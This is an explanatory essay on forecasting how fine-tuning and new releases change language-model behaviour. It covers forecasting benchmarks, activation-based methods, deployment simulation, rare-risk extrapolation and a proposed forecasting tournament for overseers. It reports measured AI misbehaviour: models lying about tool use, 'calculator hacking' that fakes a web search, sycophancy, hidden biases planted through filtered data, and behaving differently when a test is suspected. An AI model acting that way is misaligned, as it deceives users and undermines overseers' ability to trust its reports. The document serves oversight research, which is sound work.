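The simplest method is to describe the case to a language model and ask for a probability. Chen and colleagues gave 17 leading models a definition of the failure, sample quiz questions, 100 training examples, the rule for a positive outcome and the target model's current failure rate. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 48.8%, no better than chance.

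GPT-5.6 Sol named a real side effect in 86% of its trials on the datasets made by Ye and colleagues, but it only had to recognise which effect a dataset had. In AlignmentForecastBench, it had to judge whether a rise would be large enough to count, without seeing the numerical threshold.

Models are no better at forecasting their own changes. When Chen and colleagues asked each target model what fine-tuning would do to it, the AUROC was 0.448. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so this may only show that weaker models forecast badly. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested predictions of whether training one trait into a model would raise or lower another. A model predicting its own changes got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 predicting another model's changes. Claude's forecasts had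 a correlation of only about 0.21 to 0.35 with the results. Observing how a different model changed after the same training predicted the results better, as did instructing a model to adopt the first trait and observing the effect on the second.

Trial runs also improved forecasts in AlignmentForecastBench. Chen and colleagues showed three leading language models the results of training weaker models on the same dataset, and the forecasters' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the improvement came from the first trial result. A developer who wants a better forecast should therefore probably fine-tune one small model on the data before paying for a more capable forecasting model.

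### A formula with four inputs

Chen and colleagues got their best results by having language models read the data and leaving the final probability to a formula. They call the system a decomposed forecaster because it splits the question into four parts:

- The base rate (a) is how often this failure mode rose in earlier training runs, whatever the dataset.
- The coherence score (c) measures how consistently the dataset pushes towards this particular failure. GPT-5 searches the dataset, usually sampling 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and some of the examples, then gives a score from 0 to 100. The system averages five such readings.
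- The broad-spillover score (s) is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It reflects the finding behind emergent misalignment, that data which pushes hard towards one kind of misbehaviour often produces others.
- The current rate (r) is how often the target model already chooses the bad option in the quiz.

A logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability, then combines them. With each input measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

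log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96a − 0.50c + 2.40s − 0.19r

and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

| Case | Log-odds | Probability of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs average | −1.97 | 12% |
| c and s one standard deviation above average | −0.07 | 48% |
| The same, for a failure mode that often rises (a = 1) | 0.89 | 71% |
| The same, for a failure mode that seldom rises (a = −1) | −1.03 | 26% |

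The variables c and s measure almost the same thing, with a correlation of 0.97, so the negative c term offsets part of the s term. The minus sign is not evidence that data aimed directly at a failure makes that failure less likely. Removing c does not make the forecasts worse.

This system ranked the held-back cases well, with an AUROC of 0.801. Its Brier score was 0.134, only about 23% lower than the 0.173 from always forecasting the base rate (a skill score of 0.23). Its performance also depends on which models and datasets it has to predict, and its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random splits of them.

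The base rate alone had an AUROC of 0.713, higher than any language model achieved from reading the data alone. This score comes from predicting that some failures are more common than others. The base rate gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so its AUROC within any single failure mode is exactly 0.5. A formula that combined the base rate with the model's current rate, without using the data, averaged 0.70 within a failure mode. Adding the score from reading the data raised this to 0.80, so reading the data helps a developer choose between datasets.

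The system is much less useful to a developer who wants to know whether data that was harmless to the last model will be harmless to the next. Three of its four inputs do not depend on the target model, and the fourth adds little. Yet in the training cases, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from particular models reacting differently to particular datasets. Some of that variation is probably noise, but the system cannot predict the rest because it mainly measures how hazardous a dataset is.

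Fitting such a formula also requires a record of past results. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 past cases. Each fine-tuned model can supply one case for each of the 16 failure modes, so 1,000 cases require only 60 to 70 training runs. *TuneAhead* (2026) applies the same idea to intended effects, using more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs to predict a model's score on a test of general knowledge. A large developer could easily collect this much data about side effects if it measured the same failures after every run.

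### Whether the forecasts lead to safer models

AlignmentForecastBench included no human forecasters, so nobody knows whether experienced overseers would beat 0.801 or do as badly as the language models. The study by Ye and colleagues doesn't answer this, because they asked researchers which behaviour would appear, not whether anything would go wrong.

The benchmark also covers only fine-tuning on datasets of 1,000 written answers. Forecasting the effects of reinforcement learning would be harder, because the auditor would have no such answers to read.

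Chen and colleagues tested whether the forecasts were useful by using them to clean a dataset. They took 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had already passed OpenAI's content filter, used the forecasting signals to find suspicious ones, and deleted 244. This is a realistic use, because data can pass a safety screen and still make a model worse. Deleting the examples reduced misbehaviour in the quiz on all four models tested, but by at most 1.1 percentage points. On GPT-4.1, deleting 244 random examples worked better than deleting the suspicious ones.

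The researchers then had an automated auditor hold 1,500 conversations with each version of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning its behaviour was on a ten-point scale. Training on the full dataset raised the average rating by 0.13 and training on the cleaned dataset by 0.09, a difference well within the margin of error. Perhaps the chat data contained too little harmful material for cleaning to matter. When they mixed in 10% sycophantic examples, cleaning reduced misbehaviour by 26% on one model and 59% on another, though again only in the quiz. The forecasts clearly predict quiz answers, but how well they predict behaviour in conversation remains uncertain.

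### Reading a model's internal activity

The subliminal-learning experiments suggest that many of the cues that affect a model's behaviour after training are invisible to a reader of the data. If so, examining the model itself might give better forecasts. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these before training on the data begins and look for signs of how the data will change the model.

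One approach uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find the vector for flattery, for example, a researcher subtracts the model's average activations for neutral answers from its average activations for flattering ones. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. If new data moves the activations in that direction, the model will probably become more flattering.

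*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which fine-tuned models show a trait in one subject has a roughly linear relation to the rate in another, after a suitable transformation. This often holds across models and training settings. An overseer who has measured the rate of unsafe answers about medicine could then estimate the rate in other subjects without testing each one, though only after the model has been trained.

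*From Data to Behavior* tries to skip the training altogether. The method runs each of the n training examples through the untrained model and averages the activations at the last token, the final piece of text:

h = (1/n) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

It then asks the untrained model a test question, such as which animal it likes best, and adds the average to the model's activations a while it answers:

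new a = a + α × h

The number α sets the strength of the push. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour. Making the forecast took about 450 seconds on one model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for real fine-tuning.

The main test used data that had passed through filters to remove any visible link to a target, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, but that was meant to make a model favour it anyway. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B:

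| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but is too weak. An overseer relying on it would have expected a mild preference for Reagan, but the model named him almost every time. The fourth is badly wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden bias also cut the preference for New York to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general seems to have caused the drop. A method that never trains the model can easily miss such an effect, but a single trial run on harmless data would have revealed it.

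Even the good forecasts make the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. An overseer working before training would have to choose α without knowing the true rate, and the forecast depends heavily on that choice. In a test of unsafe answers, one dataset gave forecasts of 46.9% with α at 1, 52.1% at 2 and 1.1% at 3, where the model's output broke down. The true rate after training was 44.9%. Until someone shows how to set α in advance, the method can suggest the direction of a change but not a reliable rate.

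Both of these methods start from a named behaviour. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for side effects that nobody has named in advance. They study preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. They run both answers through a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona, and group features that tend to occur together into clusters. If a cluster is more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, training should strengthen it. A language model then describes each cluster.

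The researchers tried this on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on it. Forecasts for the dataset as a whole accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each cluster changed. Forecasts tied to a particular kind of prompt accounted for only 58%, partly because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also identified examples in Dolci that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. It also became more willing to go along with users' speculative theories of physics, as the method had suggested.

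This is promising evidence that unlisted side effects, the hardest kind to forecast, can be predicted. But the 90% figure is for changes in the same internal features that produced the forecast, on prompts from the same dataset, so it should be higher than the figure for behaviour in general use. Bhalla and colleagues also chose striking examples to follow up and don't report how many suggested behaviours failed to appear, which an overseer would need to know to judge how many of the tool's warnings to take seriously.

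All these methods also require access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models seldom give to outside overseers.

### Simulating a release

Once a model exists, a developer can replace much of the guesswork with measurement. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off just after a message from the user.
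2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known or newly found misbehaviour occurs, using a fixed set of grading instructions. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

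The researchers also report that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, or in 12 of 13 cases. These were all cases of prohibited content where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would run from 64% to almost 100%. OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the same 13 right. Nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so the results for all 27 cases are closer to what an overseer would experience. Of those, the simulation got 20 right and the existing test got 16.

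The strictest test used GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Hindsight therefore could not have influenced either set, but the revised forecasts came too late to inform the release decision. The table shows some of these forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

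| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast, of lying about tools, was very accurate. A forecast that assumed no change from the old model would have missed a threefold rise. The simulation did much worse on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. It predicted a large fall, but the true rate was 21 times the forecast.

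Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). Assuming no change is hard to beat when most rates barely move, as the forecasters of nudges also found. The simulation did better on larger changes, which matter most. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

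Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The resulting rates should have matched its real ones but often did not. They estimate that a perfectly realistic simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. The mismatch arose partly because the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed.

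Agents that edit files and send requests over a network are harder to simulate, because letting an untested model do these things for real could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model then tried to pick the real run from a pair containing one real and one simulated run. When the imitating model had the original record, the code files, examples of past responses and read-only access to the network, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Without these resources, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

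Replaying conversations also makes models less likely to behave well just because they suspect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly 100% of the items in OpenAI's other evaluations. People outside OpenAI can replay public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, but forecasts from these were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

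Replaying conversations would probably have helped with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the flattery was so common that even a small sample of replies would have been full of it. But sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories, so either the open-ended audit or a person would have had to flag it as misbehaviour. The audit has a short record. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that is one fairly common behaviour, and they already knew about it.

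Deployment simulation requires the trained model, so developers can use it only after they have paid for the training, when they may already have a dangerous system on their computers.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it, but a service that handles a billion would produce it about a hundred times.

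Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks by extrapolation. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester makes it and still have a small probability of complying. The researchers measure this probability for each of many requests, either from the model's own word probabilities or by asking repeatedly. They then look at how the worst case grows as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the probability of compliance that only one request in n exceeds, they find that roughly

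−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst request in 100 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, as it did here from 4 to 3, the worst request in 10,000 will succeed with probability 10^(−2.25), or 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 with probability 10^(−1.69), or 2%. The developer can thus forecast a serious weakness even if the model never complied during the test.

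In tests involving instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% would be consistent with anything from 0.1% to 10%, but the forecast is still much more informative than a test that found nothing. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the method made them in 34% of its worst-case forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

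This method needs the trained model too, and it assumes that future requests will resemble those in the test, which will not hold if attackers learn from their failures. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would have taken too much computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to estimate the risk of each request with less computation, which would allow a larger test and a shorter extrapolation.

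### What is left for human judgement

Tools that search without a preset list of behaviours produce candidates, and a person still has to decide which of them count as misbehaviour. For example, Bhalla and colleagues' method predicted that Dolci would change how often the model added web links to answers on sensitive topics. Whether this change is a fault depends on the links and on who is asking.

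An overseer also has to judge whether a new case resembles the ones a tool has learned from. The four-input formula is based on fine-tuning with 1,000 written answers. Given the inputs, it would produce a precise probability for any other kind of dataset, without indicating that it was based on a different kind. Similarly, old conversations are a poor guide to how a model with new tools will behave, because users will ask it for things they never asked before. This would have been true of OpenAI's long-running model.

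Sometimes a person knows a fact that the tool's forecast leaves out, such as a bug in a scoring program. Research on clinicians suggests correcting the forecast only for clear and specific facts, because experts who adjust a formula's predictions whenever they have a feeling about a case tend to make them less accurate.

Finally, a probability does not say what to do. Suppose a trial run costs C, a harmful update would cause a loss of L, and the trial would always reveal the harm. The trial is worth running if

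p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If the loss would be four times the cost of the trial, the cut-off is 25%. The developer would then skip the trial at the formula's forecast of 12% and run it at 48%, so the forecasting saves money. If the loss would be a hundred times the cost, the cut-off is 1%, and the developer should run the trial in both cases. Today's forecasts are therefore seldom accurate enough to justify skipping a test for the most serious failures. They are mainly useful for helping to decide which tests to run first and where to look hardest. People have to estimate L, since none of these tools measures how much harm a behaviour would do.

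## How a forecasting tournament could measure overseers' foresight

Nobody has yet measured how well a developer's staff, who know the training recipe and its history, can predict the effects of ordinary updates. A forecasting tournament could measure this by asking many people to give probabilities for the same precisely worded questions, then scoring every answer against what happens.

### The American intelligence contest

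From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, held a contest to find the most accurate way of forecasting world events. Five university-based groups recruited their own forecasters to answer questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its best method beat the simple average of an untrained control group by 60% and the other research groups by 40%. Unlike the experts in Tetlock's earlier study, these forecasters saw their own scores and a leaderboard.

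The project also ran experiments inside the contest. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working on 199 questions. Some took a 45-minute course on starting from base rates, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. Some worked alone, while others joined teams of up to 25 people who shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters.

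The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
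| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The first column applies to an overseer who forecasts before a model is trained, because no later news will improve the forecast. Training forecasters and putting them in teams helped less at that stage than it did later, but the superforecasters were already far ahead. Effort explains part of their lead. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams.

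Tetlock and colleagues estimate that recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Better methods of combining the forecasts improved accuracy by another 35% compared with a plain average. The best of these methods gave more weight to some forecasters than others and less weight to old forecasts.

*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015) reports that the top forecasters' scores did not slip back towards the average in either of two years, as they should have if the forecasters had only been lucky. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) also found that individual skill was consistent over time, and that it correlated with cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. However, the superforecasters had also gained able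 colleagues and a flattering title, so their later scores do not show how well they would have done without them.

This doesn't prove that similar methods would help people forecast the effects of training, since world politics gives forecasters a stream of news and fairly clear outcomes. But a 45-minute course is short enough that a developer could easily test whether it works for overseers.

### Why an honest forecast gets the best expected score

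A tournament needs a proper scoring rule, one under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 30% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, and 0.25 for reporting either 10% or 50%.

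Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the organisers scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who thought an event had a 30% chance would expect an error of 0.3 + 0.4p from a forecast of p, which is lowest at p = 0. Anyone who thought an event less likely than not would do best to forecast zero.

The logarithmic score is also proper. In its simplest form it is −ln(the probability given to what happened), and lower is better. It separates very small probabilities more sharply than the Brier score does. If a disaster happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.01% get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.9998, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinite penalty. Mellers and colleagues found the same effects of training and teamwork under both rules, so a tournament for overseers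 could use the Brier score for most questions and add the logarithmic score for rare events.

A proper scoring rule can become improper when scores are averaged over time. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined a rule that several public forecasting sites used, which averages the Brier score over the time a question stays open. For example, a question might have a 10% chance of resolving "yes" after two weeks and a 90% chance of resolving "no" after a year. The first two weeks make up the whole scoring period if the answer is yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is no. A high early forecast therefore improves the score a lot when it is right and worsens it only a little when it is wrong. The best-scoring forecast for those two weeks is 74%, even though the chance of "yes" is only 10%. An overseers' tournament can avoid this by setting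 one deadline before training and scoring each answer once.

### Separating calibration from resolution

The Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error and resolution are both calculated by grouping the cases that got the same forecast. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its cases where the event happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, so it is higher when the forecaster's groups differ more in how often the event happened. Both averages weight each group by its number of cases. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and depends only on the questions.

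A hypothetical forecaster assesses 100 updates, 20 of which turn out to cause trouble. The forecaster gives 60 of them a 10% chance of causing trouble, and 3 of those (5%) do. The forecaster gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 17 of those (42.5%) do.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.05)² + 0.4 × (0.40 − 0.425)² | 0.00175 |
| Resolution | 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.20)² + 0.4 × (0.425 − 0.20)² | 0.03375 |
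| Uncertainty | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.00175 − 0.03375 + 0.16 | 0.128 |

A developer would want to know all three. Poor calibration is relatively easy to fix. If an overseer always says 10% when the truth is 5%, the developer can lower each forecast to match. Poor resolution is more serious because the overseer cannot tell one update from another, and correcting the numbers won't help. In the intelligence contest, training and teamwork improved both calibration and resolution, and the superforecasters' advantage came largely from resolution.

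### Combining several people's forecasts

An average of many forecasts is usually too close to 50%, and *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end mostly push the average towards 50%. Each forecaster also stays closer to 50% because they know they have only some of the relevant information, although the group as a whole has more.

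The remedy, called extremising, moves the average away from 50%. A simple version multiplies the average's log-odds by a constant. If the average is 70% and the constant is 2, the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, or 84%. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula with one adjustable number on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several common ways of combining forecasts.

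How far to extremise depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no adjustment. If five members of a training team have read the same dataset and the same results from earlier runs, and all say 70%, their agreement adds little and 70% is probably the right combined forecast. If instead one knows the data, another the scoring program and a third the model's past failures, the combined forecast should be higher. A tournament could estimate the right extremising constant for overseers from its first hundred or so outcomes, then test it on later ones.

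Sempere and Lawsen also show that the improper time-averaged rule can reward extremising even when it makes forecasts less accurate. They think this could have inflated the apparent benefit of extremising in the original contest by perhaps 10% to 20%, but that the Good Judgment Project would still have won.

### Professionals and bots in 2026

A new tournament should include AI forecasters, because they are now about as good as skilled people on ordinary questions. In spring 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions about subjects such as business, politics and technology. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

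*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was only 0.26 points in the summer contest, which chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots made the bot team worse. The median forecast of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, so a developer who consults AI forecasters should pick a few with good records.

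The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate benchmark. It is uncertain whether the skill carries over to less common questions. The first open problem in Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) is conditional forecasting, which means predicting what will follow if something else happens. Every forecast about a planned training change is conditional, and GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on AlignmentForecastBench are a reason for caution.

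### Drawing updates from the real pipeline

The tournament should begin with a list of every training change that a developer plans over a year or two, including routine ones. An outside organiser should then draw a random sample from the list. Testing people on known surprises, such as the results of training on insecure code or on Ye and colleagues' datasets, would exaggerate how often training goes wrong and reward anyone who had read the literature.

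To get enough novel changes to study, the organiser can sample them at a higher rate than routine ones, as long as the analysis corrects for it. Suppose a developer plans 900 routine changes and 100 novel ones, and the organiser samples 90 routine and 50 novel. Serious side effects appear in 3 of the 90 and 10 of the 50. The raw rate, 13 out of 140 or 9%, makes the developer's work look riskier than it is because novel changes are overrepresented. Each routine change in the sample stands for ten and each novel one for two, so the estimate for the whole pipeline is 30 + 20 = 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

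For each change, the organiser writes the questions and finalises the tests before training starts. About ten behaviours per change would cover the main failure modes. Forecasters then submit their probabilities and a short reason by a deadline. The reasons show whether a forecaster who was right had also identified the cause, and recording them beforehand keeps hindsight from influencing them. After training, evaluators who work for neither the developer nor the forecasters run the tests without seeing the forecasts.

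At least four kinds of forecaster should answer every question:

- the developer's staff, with the team that planned the change scored separately from colleagues who did not
- outside forecasters, both machine-learning researchers and people with good records on other subjects
- AI forecasters, including a formula like the one Chen and colleagues fitted to earlier training runs
- a base-rate rule, which forecasts that each behaviour will rise as often as it did in earlier updates

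Comparing forecasters with the base-rate rule shows whether they improve on a simple record of the past. If developers beat outsiders, the reason could be skill or access. To find out which, the organiser could randomly split the outsiders into three groups. One would see only a summary of the change, the second would see the full data and recipe, and the third would also see the result of a trial run on a small model. A regulator could then compare the groups' accuracy to see how much each kind of access improves forecasts.

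Every forecaster has to answer all the questions they receive. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 would expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they knew that probability exactly. Forecasters who can choose their questions will therefore avoid training updates whose effects are uncertain, which are the ones where an overseer most needs help.

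Prizes should depend on score rather than rank. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 rivals on five questions. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time after distorting two answers. The incentive to distort answers shrinks as the number of questions grows. Competition for rank also discourages people from sharing what they know. Nine of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus at the time commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. The tournament should require overseers to explain their forecasts and keep the explanations sealed until the deadline.

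The contest should also run for at least two years, so that the organiser can check whether the overseers who forecast best in the first year still outperform the others in the second.

### A complete sample question

The figures in this example are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Planned change | The developer will fine-tune its current model on 40,000 customer-service conversations, using the data and recipe it lodged with the organiser on 1 March. |
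| Question | Will the trained model agree with users' false claims more often than the current model does, by at least 2 percentage points? |
| Test | The evaluator gives both models the same 4,000 prompts, in each of which a user states something false and asks for an opinion. The developer has not seen these prompts. A grading program that does not know which model wrote an answer marks whether it agrees with the claim, and two people check 400 of its marks. |
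| Known beforehand | The current model agrees in 6.0% of its answers. Six training runs on harmless data changed the rate by between −0.4 and +0.9 points. Seven of the developer's last 50 updates raised it by at least 2 points. |
| Resolves "yes" if | The new model's rate is at least 2.0 points higher than the current model's. |
| Resolves "no" if | The rate rises by less than 2.0 points, stays the same or falls. |
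| Void if | A technical fault stops the training, or the two people reject more than 40 of the 400 marks. |
| If the plan changes | The original version enters the draw for training in isolation. |
| Deadline | Noon on 8 March. Training starts on 9 March. |
| Answer | A probability from 0.1% to 99.9%, and a reason of up to 200 words. |

The base-rate rule would give 14%. A forecaster might predict a higher figure after noticing that the best-rated conversations in the data are those where the agent gives in to an angry customer.

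The 2-point threshold is above the drift from harmless training and excludes rises too small to matter. With 4,000 prompts, the sampling error in the difference is about 0.6 points, so the question could resolve either way if an update's true effect is close to 2 points. This adds noise equally for all forecasters.

### Scoring predictions that nobody put on a list

Forecasters who are asked about a specific behaviour know to consider it. To measure whether overseers can foresee side effects that no question mentions, the organiser asks each of them before training to write down up to five specific changes they expect. After training, evaluators search for any new behaviour in the model, and judges who don't know who wrote each prediction decide which ones match the evaluators' findings.

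Evaluators can score an overseer's list of predicted changes by the share that appear and by the share of all observed changes that the list includes. If an overseer lists five changes and two of them appear, 40% of the predictions are hits and 60% are false alarms. If the evaluators found eight changes in all, the overseer foresaw 25% of them. Both measures matter because a longer list catches more side effects but also raises more false alarms.

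Forecasters could score well by being vague. Almost any training changes a model's tone, so a prediction that the tone will change is nearly always right. The organiser can detect this by having the judges also compare each prediction with the findings from a different, randomly chosen update. If a forecaster's predictions match the update they were made for 40% of the time and other updates 35% of the time, the forecaster has learned what training usually does but hardly anything about the specific dataset.

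A second round produces proper scores. The organiser pools everyone's predictions, removes duplicates and adds some from other updates. Before training begins, all forecasters give a probability for each prediction, treated as a yes-or-no question. Side effects that nobody listed need a separate count, which may be the tournament's most important number for oversight because it measures how often developers would have had no reason to test for a side effect that occurred.

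The evaluators will miss some side effects too. Two teams working separately can estimate how many. If one finds 12 changes, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's changes. It probably found about half of all the changes, so the total is about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The teams found 16 between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. If the teams use similar methods, they will miss similar changes, and the true total will be higher.

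### When a forecast changes the update

Developers want forecasts so that they can act on them, but acting on them can ruin the measurement. In the earlier example of 100 updates, a forecaster flagged 5 of the 10 harmful ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. If the developer cancels all 23, the only harmful updates on record will be the 5 that the forecaster missed, so the forecaster will look useless despite having flagged half of the harmful updates.

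It also distorts people's answers. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues studied systems in which experts predict the effects of several possible actions and a decision maker then picks one. Only forecasts for the chosen action can be scored. An overseer who thinks an update has a 50% chance of causing trouble expects a poor Brier score of 0.25 for saying so, and could avoid it by saying 95% and getting the update cancelled.

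The developer can fix this by training a random share of the cancelled updates anyway. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) attributes to Chen, Kash and colleagues' line of work a theorem that honest forecasting is the best strategy only if every possible decision has some chance of being the real one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes how scores can then give forecasters the same expected reward as if every forecast counted. If a cancelled update has a probability r of going ahead, its score is multiplied by 1/r when it does, so its expected weight is r × (1/r) = 1. With r at one half, the developer would train about 12 of the 23 cancelled updates and count each result twice. A smaller r requires fewer training runs but lets a few results dominate the total.

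*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that in business, this remedy means deliberately taking some actions that the forecasters expect to be worse. A developer can avoid most of the harm by training the model without releasing it. The developer would run the model on isolated computers with no internet access and no real users, then delete it after the tests. The organiser should make the random draw after the deadline, so that no forecaster knows which cancelled updates will go ahead.

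*Eliciting Social Knowledge* describes how to keep forecasts honest without a random draw when people submit them simultaneously and cannot be sure what the combined forecast will be. Sealed forecasts would give the tournament some of this benefit, but it would still need the draw because cancelled updates have no outcomes.

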